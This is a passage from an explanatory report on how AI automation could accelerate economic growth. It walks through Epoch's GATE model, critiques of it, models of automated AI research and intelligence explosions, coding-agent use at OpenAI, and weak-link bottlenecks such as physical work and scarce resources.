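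The rest of the AI money pays for research. Better chip designs raise H, and better algorithms raise S, the useful work each operation does. Both follow the same kind of formula, which for software is

growth of S = θ · R^0.14 / S^0.11

R is research spending, and Epoch chose θ to reproduce the recent pace of progress. The exponents mean that spending ten times as much speeds up progress by only 38%, and that progress slows as the easy ideas run out. It slows further as software efficiency approaches its limit, which by default is 10,000 times the 2025 level. Unlike better chip designs, which help only with new chips, new algorithms improve every chip already installed.

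Effective compute, C, is then

C = Q · S

Effective compute grows about 3.4-fold in the first year, according to a rough calculation that assumes companies keep spending $200 billion a year on chips. The stock of chips almost doubles, even after subtracting old chips that drop out, and software improves by 70%.

### From computing power to tasks

GATE links AI's abilities to the largest training run. AI starts with 10% of tasks. Nothing changes until training compute passes a threshold, after which the automated share rises steadily with each tenfold increase:

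share = 10% + 90% · (log C* − 30.6) / 5.9

Here log is the base-10 logarithm, and C* is the training run's effective compute, adjusted for the improvement from letting AI compute for longer on each task. By default, this adjustment can make C* about 300 times the run's effective compute. Each tenfold increase in C* automates another 15% of all tasks until C* reaches 10^36.5, when AI can do all of them.

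The largest training run at the start of 2025 had used about 5×10^25 operations. In GATE, a run needs about 230 times as much effective compute to begin automating new tasks. All the AI computing power in the world in early 2025 could perform about 200 times as many operations in a year as the largest run had used, and the imaginary planner who makes every decision in GATE can put all of it into a single run. One year is therefore nearly enough to reach the threshold in the model. Real companies compete for chips and need many of them to serve customers, so assuming a single planner makes automation start much too early.

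AI workers also need compute to do their jobs. Epoch based the compute requirement for the easiest task on software that reads printed characters, and the requirement for the hardest on estimates of what the human brain computes, with some allowance for the brain's efficiency. In the model, the hardest task needs a billion times as much compute as the easiest.

| Task, ranked from easiest to hardest | Operations a year to match one person | AI workers the initial compute could run |
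|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | 10 trillion |
| 30% of the way up | 5×10^17 | 20 billion |
| Halfway | 3×10^19 | 300 million |
| 70% of the way up | 2×10^21 | 5 million |
| Hardest | 10^24 | 10,000 |

The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so computing power is plentiful for the easier tasks and extremely scarce for the hardest. These figures apply when the training run is large enough for the task. If the run is only a tenth of the necessary size, AI can still do the task, but each AI worker needs 100 times as much computing power.

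### From tasks to output

The production function is close to the standard one:

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

T combines all tasks done by people and AI, using the CES formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks that AI can't do are weak links. A is constant, so technology outside AI never improves. Capital also has adjustment costs, but they are much lower than those for chips.

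The table shows the largest possible effect of automation on output, assuming unlimited AI workers on every automated task and no change in capital. It starts from an economy that already has unlimited AI workers on 10% of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output, default settings | Output, elasticity of 0.17 | Output, workers can't change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
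| 50% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 38 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

Even at an elasticity of 0.17, the lowest in Epoch's range, output rises by more than half when AI does half of all tasks, because people who used to do those tasks can help with the rest.

How much automation raises the growth rate depends mostly on how fast it happens. Going from 10% to 30% of tasks automated can raise output by a factor of 1.5, which is growth of 23% a year if it takes two years but only 2% a year if it takes 20. Growth in GATE is so fast largely because the model's planner can automate quickly and has a strong incentive to.

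### Choosing how much to reinvest

The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research so as to maximize the well-being of a typical household over all future years:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

c is consumption per person, g is population growth (0.25% a year), and β is the rate at which people discount the future (5% a year). With η at 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 63% less to someone who is twice as rich. People therefore give up consumption today only if they get a good deal more later.

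Under the default values, investment in AI brings the planner a very large return. Suppose the planner spends $200 billion a year on chips for two years and uses all AI compute for training. By the end, AI can do about 19% of tasks instead of 10%. Once there is enough compute to run AI workers on the new tasks, output could be up to 19% higher, or about $20 trillion a year. That annual gain is 50 times the $400 billion spent on chips. The planner therefore keeps raising investment until chips become so expensive that investing more is no longer worthwhile.

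In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, the default run immediately assigned 20% of world output to AI. Potlogea and Ho's later *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They estimate that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that AI would capture much of that after full automation, so reaching it sooner would be worth an enormous amount.

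### Growth with the brakes on

In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth at full automation, but they had not expected so much growth before then.

Epoch added three optional features to slow growth in the model. The first reduces the return to research, since a company that makes a discovery can't keep all the benefits. The second makes investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and the third prevents workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year, about the peak rate in East Asia's twentieth-century booms, when AI can do 40% of tasks. Growth is still explosive around full automation.

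Two problems weaken this evidence. First, with the second feature on, investors may believe that AI will stall after automating 30% of tasks, but in the simulation the automated share always reaches the highest level they considered possible. Their doubts can delay investment but never prove correct. Second, according to the documentation, GATE probably gives poor predictions close to full automation, where growth becomes explosive with the three features on. The result at 40% of tasks avoids the second problem and is the more useful of the two results.

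The announcement gives a wider range for growth during the period of automation, from 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or between 6% and 60%. Even with conservative assumptions about research, most tasks in the model are automated within two decades. Epoch recommends reading such results as a description of how the process might work, not as precise predictions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* nevertheless applied the growth rates to American GDP to compare them with the forecasts of Acemoglu and others. The comparison shows how far apart the assumptions are, but the GATE figure is not what Epoch expects to happen.

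### How much the settings matter

In Epoch's experience, the most important inputs are the compute needed for full automation, the distance between the first new automation and the last, the returns to chip research, and the returns to software research. Epoch promised a full sensitivity analysis but released the model without one. The equations show how much depends on the compute needed for full automation, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations.

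| Compute needed for full automation | Growth in the largest training run before AI does any new tasks | Growth before AI can do all tasks | Time to full automation at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 6-fold | 60,000-fold | 5 years |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 230-fold | 200-million-fold | 8 years |
| 10^41 | 24,000-fold | 6-trillion-fold | 13 years |

The last column uses the pace of effective compute growth that Korinek reported in 2024. The column probably understates the time in the bottom row, because chips and software would have to keep improving at that pace even as they approached their limits. It also leaves out the planner, whose spending could speed up progress at the start.

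The elasticity has less effect on whether growth accelerates than on how far it goes. Potlogea and Ho found that much stronger complementarity between tasks usually did not prevent a large acceleration. The table of output explains part of this result, but it also shows that the elasticity makes a larger difference to output as automation advances. With 90% of tasks automated, output could be 38 times as high at the default elasticity but less than six times as high at the lowest one.

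Adjustment costs limit how many chips a sudden increase in spending can buy. The exponent in the cost formula is 4 by default, and Epoch considers 3 to 5 reasonable. Spending $25 trillion on chips in a year would add 12 times the existing stock with an exponent of 3, but only about three times with an exponent of 5. The effect is largest in the first few years, because adding the same number of chips is easier when the existing stock is larger.

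### What companies actually spend

According to the announcement, the model's investment would be roughly 50 times the level in early 2025, even at 10% of world output. An investment of $25 trillion in a single year is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centers over several years.

Spending has risen quickly since. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. If spending rose from $200 billion in 2024 by enough to sustain that growth, and each dollar bought about a third more computing every year, as in GATE, it would be around $700 billion in 2026. If each dollar still bought only as much computing as in 2024, it would be about $1.25 trillion. These estimates are rough, but even the higher one is about 1% of world output and a twentieth of what the planner would have spent in 2025.

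Potlogea and Ho considered several reasons for the difference between modeled and actual investment. AI companies can't collect all the benefits of their discoveries, investors may fear regulation or special taxes, and nobody knows how much it will cost to automate work that requires robots. Reducing the return to research hardly changed the model's figure for investment in 2025. Adding investors' doubts about automation lowered it from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause, but they concluded that the world may well be investing too little in AI.

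Limits on financing may also explain the gap between the model's first-year investment and actual investment. According to the documentation, the world saves about 27% of its output. Investing 24% of output in AI would leave little for houses, roads and ordinary factories unless people consumed much less. A planner certain that every task can be automated could order this, but a company has to persuade lenders, who might lose their money if a competitor builds a better system. An error this large more likely means that the model lacks something investors know about, though it doesn't prove that current investment is high enough.

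### Measurements and guesses

The most reliable inputs are the ordinary economic ones. Those that matter most for AI are largely guesses.

| Input | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World output and workforce | $110 trillion and 3.6 billion people | World Bank statistics, with output projected forward |
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Past improvement in chips |
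| Software efficiency | Doubles every 16 months | The slow end of measurements on narrow tests |
| Effect of research spending | Exponent of 0.14 | A study of the chess program Stockfish, with an adjustment for prices |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | Estimates for the whole economy, not for individual tasks |
| Cost of expanding chip production | Exponent of 4 | A guess that chips are harder to expand than other capital |
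| Limit on software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | A guess; anything from 100 to a trillion seemed possible |
| Compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Where new automation begins | 10^30.6 operations | A guess about what AI will do after ten more years of growth |

Some of the measurements are also weak proxies. Nobody knows whether research on AI responds to money as research on a chess program does. The training compute that Cotra estimated would also be hard to reach. Even with software at its limit, full automation under the default settings takes a training run of about 10^30 physical operations. Erdil and colleagues cite research showing that delays in moving data between chips can severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. GATE has no such limit because its single measure of compute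 treats a million chips working together as one chip a million times as fast.

### What economists objected to

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, recommended publishing it. He thought its treatment of hardware and software would become a benchmark and praised it for taking bottlenecks seriously, which technology leaders often don't. His main concern was that the paper keeps the elasticity fixed, even though people and AI could be complements at first and substitutes later. AI that does routine work can make an experienced employee more valuable, for example, but a better system might later supervise that employee or take over the job. He also pointed out that the paper leaves out new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed.

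In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) were more skeptical, putting the chance of 23% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Housing, clinical trials and mining would all have to speed up within two years, or other sectors would have to grow even faster to make up for them.

Their more basic objection was to the link between compute and automation, which they considered essentially made up. For example, software now writes most of their show's transcript, but without it they probably wouldn't have produced one, so automating the task saved them little work. Counting it as a share of existing labor would exaggerate the gain. They also doubted that one elasticity could describe every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus, although they acknowledged that macroeconomists make this assumption all the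 time.

GATE leaves out prices, wages and competition between AI companies. Golub suggested adding taxes and subsidies to see how policy changes the path. He also questioned the assumption that companies do too little AI research, since they don't bear all the harm from accidents or misuse and so might do too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On not feeling the AGI*, worried that GATE omits legal, regulatory and social obstacles. Erdil and colleagues list most of these omissions themselves, along with the robots that physical work would need and shortages of training data.

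These criticisms mostly weaken the predictions about timing. A shortage of data, or a law that delays robot surgeons, can stretch a two-year change over decades, and the same automation then produces ordinary growth. The criticisms have less effect on the finding that growth can accelerate before AI does everything, because in the equations that finding follows from rapid automation and workers' ability to move to other tasks.

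Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* still listed calibrating GATE with real-world data as future work. About a year after GATE's release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* used the model to test whether AI could rebuild its website from the paper and the original page. According to the article, GATE has more than forty parameters and optional features that can make simulations unstable. A strange result can therefore come from the assumptions or from the software failing to find the best plan.

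Some AI researchers think GATE is too conservative because it holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI never discovers a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. AI can improve chips and algorithms, but only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research. Erdil and colleagues left out AI-driven progress in other technology partly because it would in many cases make growth accelerate until consumption became infinite, and the planner's problem would then be very hard to solve.

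## AI that does research and the pace of growth

Neither GATE nor the estimates based on task savings count the discoveries that AI might make in other fields, such as new drugs, materials and production methods. AI that can do research could also improve AI itself, and the improved AI could then do more research. This feedback makes growth accelerate only if each round of discoveries adds to research faster than new ideas get harder to find.

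### How research turns into growth

Economists usually describe research with a formula like this one:

growth of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of software, the density of computer chips or the TFP of a whole economy. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

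If λ is 1 and β is 4, research effort has to grow 4% a year to keep A growing 1% a year. If effort stays constant, A's growth fades toward zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the growth, but it lasts only while research effort keeps rising.

With these numbers, a permanent doubling of research effort raises TFP by 7% after ten years and 19% in the long run, even without any feedback. Even if discoveries take longer to come into use than the formula allows, they could raise TFP by more than the 0.66% that Acemoglu expected from savings on existing tasks.

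AI adds feedback because better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. S then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes one year.

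| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 0 | Equally long | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| −0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |

In the first two rows, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than eight years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but a lot could change before then.

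Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* expresses the same threshold in terms of how many times the technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is greater than one. In the formula above, its long-run value is λ/β. GATE uses the same formula for software, but without this direct feedback from AI to research.

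### Harder ideas and faster chips

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, modeled growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across industries, products and firms, they found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

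The chip figures suggest that automated research would sustain its growth. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which puts λ/β near 5, far above the threshold. Ideas about chips got harder to find, but each one improved chips so much that a research workforce made of chips could have grown faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

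Across the American economy as a whole, by contrast, TFP has grown about 1% a year despite a large increase in research. If research effort grew 4% a year, λ/β is only a quarter, so feedback from TFP to research would fade quickly. Anyone arguing for explosive growth therefore has to start with fields that improve unusually fast and explain how their progress would spread to the rest of the economy.

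Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. If so, once AI can do all the work of developing AI, far better systems could follow within months, even without more chips.

That comparison probably overstates the researchers' contribution, because some of the progress came from having much more computing power for experiments every year. With the number of chips fixed, the same researchers would have achieved less, so λ/β for software without new chips could be below one even if the historical ratio is above one.

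### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate growth on its own can still do so in combination with others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a semi-endogenous growth model with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. They distinguish technological feedback between research sectors, as when better software helps design better chips, from economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

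This example uses the ratio of 5 for chips and invented numbers for software to show how the loops add up. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its chip performance multiplied by its software efficiency. Suppose that number doubles.

- Software improves by 0.8 doublings. By itself, this is below the threshold, and progress would fade.
- AI does only 5% of the work in chip research, so doubling the AI researchers adds just 0.05 doublings of effort there. With a ratio of 5, chips improve by 0.25 doublings.
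- The two improvements together let the company run 1.05 doublings more AI researchers, so the next round is larger than the last.

If the extra output also pays for more chips, the total rises further. So when software alone is already close to the threshold, a small amount of automation outside software can push the total over it.

Davidson and his co-authors simulated their model using values that match recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Output can't become infinite, so the six years are best read as the time until the model stops describing a possible economy. They start after software research is fully automated, which hasn't happened yet.

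Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The required speed depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: the same compute supplies more research work, and people are needed for a smaller share of research tasks. Both effects are necessary in this model because research tasks complement each other.

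If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do at most quadruples research effort, because human researchers can concentrate on the tasks that remain, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. For research effort to grow as fast as the technology, each 1% improvement in AI must then let it take over at least 0.5% of the tasks still left to people. If AI only gets cheaper at tasks it can already do, the feedback from better AI to more research effort eventually stops.

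The number of useful researchers may also be limited. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Economists estimate λ from teams of people, then apply it to AI workforces that might be thousands of times larger. At some point, additional researchers may have nothing to work on because each step depends on the result of the one before. Epoch still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but probably later than this assumption implies.

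### Whether more researchers need more chips

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked what happens if AI can fully replace human researchers but the number of chips stays the same. They combined cognitive labor and experimental compute in a CES production function and derived the conditions for explosive software progress.

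| Elasticity between research compute and labor | Condition for explosive progress with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times the weight of labor is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

If the elasticity is below one, even unlimited AI researchers could raise research effort only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion too. An elasticity below one would therefore practically rule out an explosion from software alone, although AI researchers could still bring a one-time gain before reaching the ceiling.

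To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wages rose while compute became much cheaper. If companies can easily use compute in place of people, they should have bought far more compute per employee. In the first version of the model they did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.6, which means compute and labor are good substitutes.

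The second version measures research compute by the number of large experiments it could run, instead of the number of operations. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at close to the size of the company's best models, which kept growing. The estimated elasticity is −0.1. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

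Both versions start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The first version uses the price of a single operation, which fell. By that measure, companies spent more on the input that got cheaper, as buyers do when inputs are good substitutes. The second version uses the price of a test near the size of the best models, which rose faster than wages. On this measure, companies spent more on the input that got more expensive, which happens when an input is hard to replace.

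The data can't show which version is correct. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of possible experiments constant. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, the estimate should not have changed when they allowed for the size of training runs, and it changed completely.

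Even a correct estimate for those years might not apply to AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at learning from small experiments. If it were better, it would need less compute for each discovery, and the ceiling would rise. For example, a researcher who can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two more possible bottlenecks, the compute for training new models and the compute for running AI researchers. It leaves it to future work to estimate whether feedback that includes the wider economy is strong enough to sustain itself.

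### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI had contributed almost nothing to research before 2025, but economists can no longer assume this about current research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company's research staff made only modest use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) at the start of 2026. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher's use was worth more than $600 a day at list prices.

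Use has continued to grow. Emberson calculated the recent pace from OpenAI's figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. By October, median use was $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest use at up to $23,000.

The agents are also succeeding more often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often they finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

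These are large changes in seven months, and they make it hard to argue that AI research will stay a human activity for long. They are weaker evidence of how much faster the research is going, because the work people still do slows it down. High-level planning still made up very little of what agents did at OpenAI in August. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, perhaps followed later by compute. It doubts that overall progress will keep pace with its measures of activity.

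Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents made individual researchers only somewhat more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on those assumptions, but it is a better guide to S in the formula than the amount of code.

### A sudden improvement in prediction

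Pretraining loss is more direct evidence about progress. It measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki (2026) reported this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 of these models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss suddenly began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. It had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and over the nine months to November it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

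This fall in loss looks like the acceleration in the growth models, but it began too early for AI agents doing research to have started it. The first of the better AI models came out around March, and agents did less work than people at OpenAI until June. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Two years of progress at the old pace would account for less than half of the fall. But the old pace may have been unusually slow because of OpenAI's difficulties, and larger training runs could explain much of the rest. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas it should keep falling quickly if AI research is now driving the improvement.

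Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due largely to that later training.

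According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), broader capability indexes do not show the break seen in the loss of OpenAI's models. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the earlier speed-up that came with reasoning models did not show on every measure either. The exception among its four measures was a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not focused their recent training on that kind of work.

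### From better AI to a richer economy

Even clear proof that AI was speeding up AI research would not show whether the whole economy would grow faster. A stands for software quality in a model of OpenAI's research, but for TFP in a model of the whole economy, where λ/β seems to be much lower. For TFP to accelerate, AI also has to make discoveries in medicine, energy and manufacturing, or do enough other work to fund much more research.

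World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* applies a test directly to the economy, in which growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, whether the AI designs new models or provides services. OpenAI's figures show what its researchers' use of AI would cost at list prices, but nobody has measured how much that work will eventually add to output.

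AI research is also unusually easy to automate. An AI agent can write a program, run it and read the result entirely on a computer. In drug research, someone still has to make the compound, give it to patients and wait to see whether they recover. If such steps stay slow, growth may accelerate very gradually even if AI does excellent research, as Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find in a model where scarce tasks limit output.

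## Why scarce tasks could keep growth slow

Slow clinical trials are a weak link in research, and the rest of the economy has weak links too. If AI makes most work cheap but leaves some of it scarce, the scarce part can limit total output. That limit depends on how much work AI leaves to people and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which economists have measured only roughly.

### What an economy gains from free tasks

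Take an economy of equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. The formula for output then becomes

Y = 1 / ∫ [1/X(i)] di

The average speed of a car journey follows the same rule. If a car could cross half the distance in no time but drove the rest at its usual speed, the journey would still take half as long as before, so the average speed would only double.

Now suppose machines do a share s of all tasks in unlimited amounts, while the amount of every other task stays the same. The free tasks drop out of the sum, and output rises from 1 to

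Y = 1 / (1 − s)

If the people who used to do the free tasks spread out evenly over the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers. Output then rises by the same factor again:

Y = 1 / (1 − s)²

| Share of tasks made free | Output if freed workers do nothing else | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
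| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Charles Jones points out that unlimited software would add little to GDP. If software makes up 2% of the economy, an endless free supply of it raises output by about 2%, because people still need houses, meals and medical care. Hulten's theorem would instead imply an unlimited gain.

Jones's example is convincing for software as people use it now. But cheap software might also let firms automate bookkeeping or truck driving, which would make s much larger than 2%. An estimate of what AI could add therefore has to count all the work AI could take over, not just the product that gets cheaper first.

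Assuming that AI can do an unlimited amount of each automated task is also optimistic. Suppose machines only multiply that amount by ten, and freed workers don't move to other tasks. Automating 2% of tasks then raises output by 1.8% instead of 2%, and automating 90% raises it 5.3-fold instead of tenfold. The tasks not yet automated are the main limit early on, but the supply of machines also matters later. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if AI never adds more than nine times the existing input to any task, even full automation can raise output only tenfold.

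### A slow start and a fast finish

The same formulas show how growth changes as automation spreads. Suppose AI makes one more percentage point of all tasks free every year.

| Share of tasks already free | Growth a year if freed workers do nothing else | Growth a year if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 75% | 4% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | 20% | 40% |

The growth rate takes fifty years to double and then rises sharply. For most of that time, the economy would grow at a familiar pace while machines took over one occupation after another. Jones and Tonetti found this kind of gradual acceleration.

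Weak links in research add to the delay. Suppose, as before, that research effort has to grow 4% a year to keep TFP growing 1% a year. If AI made half of all research tasks free and researchers moved to the other half, research effort would quadruple. After ten years, TFP would be 19% higher than otherwise, which is less than 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. If AI did 90% of research tasks and researchers didn't move to the rest, effort would rise tenfold and TFP would be 41% higher after ten years. These figures leave out any further research that higher TFP would make possible, but they show that a large increase in research effort can produce a much smaller increase in TFP.

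Erdil and Besiroglu use the same arithmetic to argue for explosive growth, since automating the last tasks adds the most output. Both predictions could be right if growth stays slow in the decades before those tasks are automated and speeds up afterward.

Economists disagree about whether the pace would hold. If AI instead automates 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at 1% forever, or at 2% if workers move to the tasks that are left. Aghion and colleagues described this kind of steady growth. The limit disappears as s approaches one, but that may happen very slowly if the last tasks are also the hardest.

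### Can workers move to the scarce tasks?

When AI has automated 90% of tasks, output is ten times as high if the workers who did those tasks don't move to the remaining ones. It is 55 times as high if half of them move and a hundred times as high if they all do. Moving workers to scarce tasks is therefore one of the main ways an economy can reorganize around its weak links.

*GATE* models only two extremes, in which either all workers move to other work at once or none do. It calls the second extremely conservative, but also notes that studies of large labor market shocks typically find substantial obstacles to moving between industries, occupations and regions. An accountant can't become a nurse in a few months, and may never want to. Over a generation, though, young people can train for different work, so the result that assumes full movement is a better guide to the distant future than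 to the first decade.

Firms can also learn to use less of a scarce task. For example, a hospital short of nurses could monitor more patients at home. This raises the elasticity of substitution in the formula, so a value that fits the economy over five years may be too low over thirty. Firms have no such workaround for some scarce tasks, such as Restrepo's bottleneck work.

### Physical work

The most obvious scarce tasks are physical. Language models work with text and computer code, so they can't by themselves do the manual work of a builder or a care worker. Erdil and Besiroglu think the difficulty of building general-purpose robots is one of the more compelling reasons explosive growth might not happen.

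Suppose physical work makes up half of all tasks and AI makes the other half free over 20 years. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output doubles if no workers move into physical work, which adds 3.5% a year. If all the other workers move, output quadruples, which adds 7.2% a year. Either would be a historic boom, but far below 30% a year. Growth then returns to its old rate until robots improve.

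The figure of one half is invented. Epoch's *GATE* doesn't distinguish between physical and mental work, partly because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or how many robots it would take to do them.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the delay would last 30 to 40 years at most. They base this on studies of the gap between the training compute AI would need to start noticeably affecting the economy and the compute it would need to do everything. The largest plausible gap they found was a factor of about 10 billion. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the slower of Davidson's two rates, AI companies would close that gap in 25 years.

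This reply is strong for mental work but weaker for robots. Korinek and Suh argue that computation also greatly limits the automation of physical tasks, because machines need so much of it to see and move. But a robot also needs motors, batteries and sensitive hands, and training compute is a poor measure of how long it takes to build the hundreds of millions of robots needed.

### Energy, land and the time it takes to build

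Some inputs stay scarce even if AI can do every task, such as the fixed resource in Korinek and Suh's model. As people invest, each new machine has less of that resource to work with, so the return on new machines falls. Investment stops raising output once the return has fallen to 14%, which is just enough to cover wear on the machines and compensate people for waiting to consume.

How soon that happens depends on the resource's share of income. The table holds technology constant and starts from an economy in which every task is automated and one unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year.

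| Share of income going to the fixed resource | Output when growth stops (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10%, as Korinek and Suh assume | 37,000 |
| 20% | 67 |
| 30% | 8 |

If the scarce resource's share is 10%, the limit is very distant, but growth slows long before the economy reaches it. Even if people invested all their output and nothing wore out, annual growth would fall below 30% after ten years. With a share of 30%, output would stop growing after about three doublings. The table doesn't account for any rise in the share as the resource becomes scarcer.

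Better technology can loosen the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises American TFP by about 0.32%. If AI does the research, growth can still accelerate as long as 1% more of every input that people can build raises output by more than 0.68%. Fixed resources could then account for almost a third of production without preventing an acceleration. This result doesn't establish whether growth would reach 30% before some other limit applied.

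Absolute physical limits are further away still. *GATE* includes a limit based on heat, because computers turn electricity into heat that the planet has to shed. It caps computing's energy use at 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and assumes chips as efficient as the current technology could ever make them. At that limit, there would be about 20 billion times as much computing as the model starts with.

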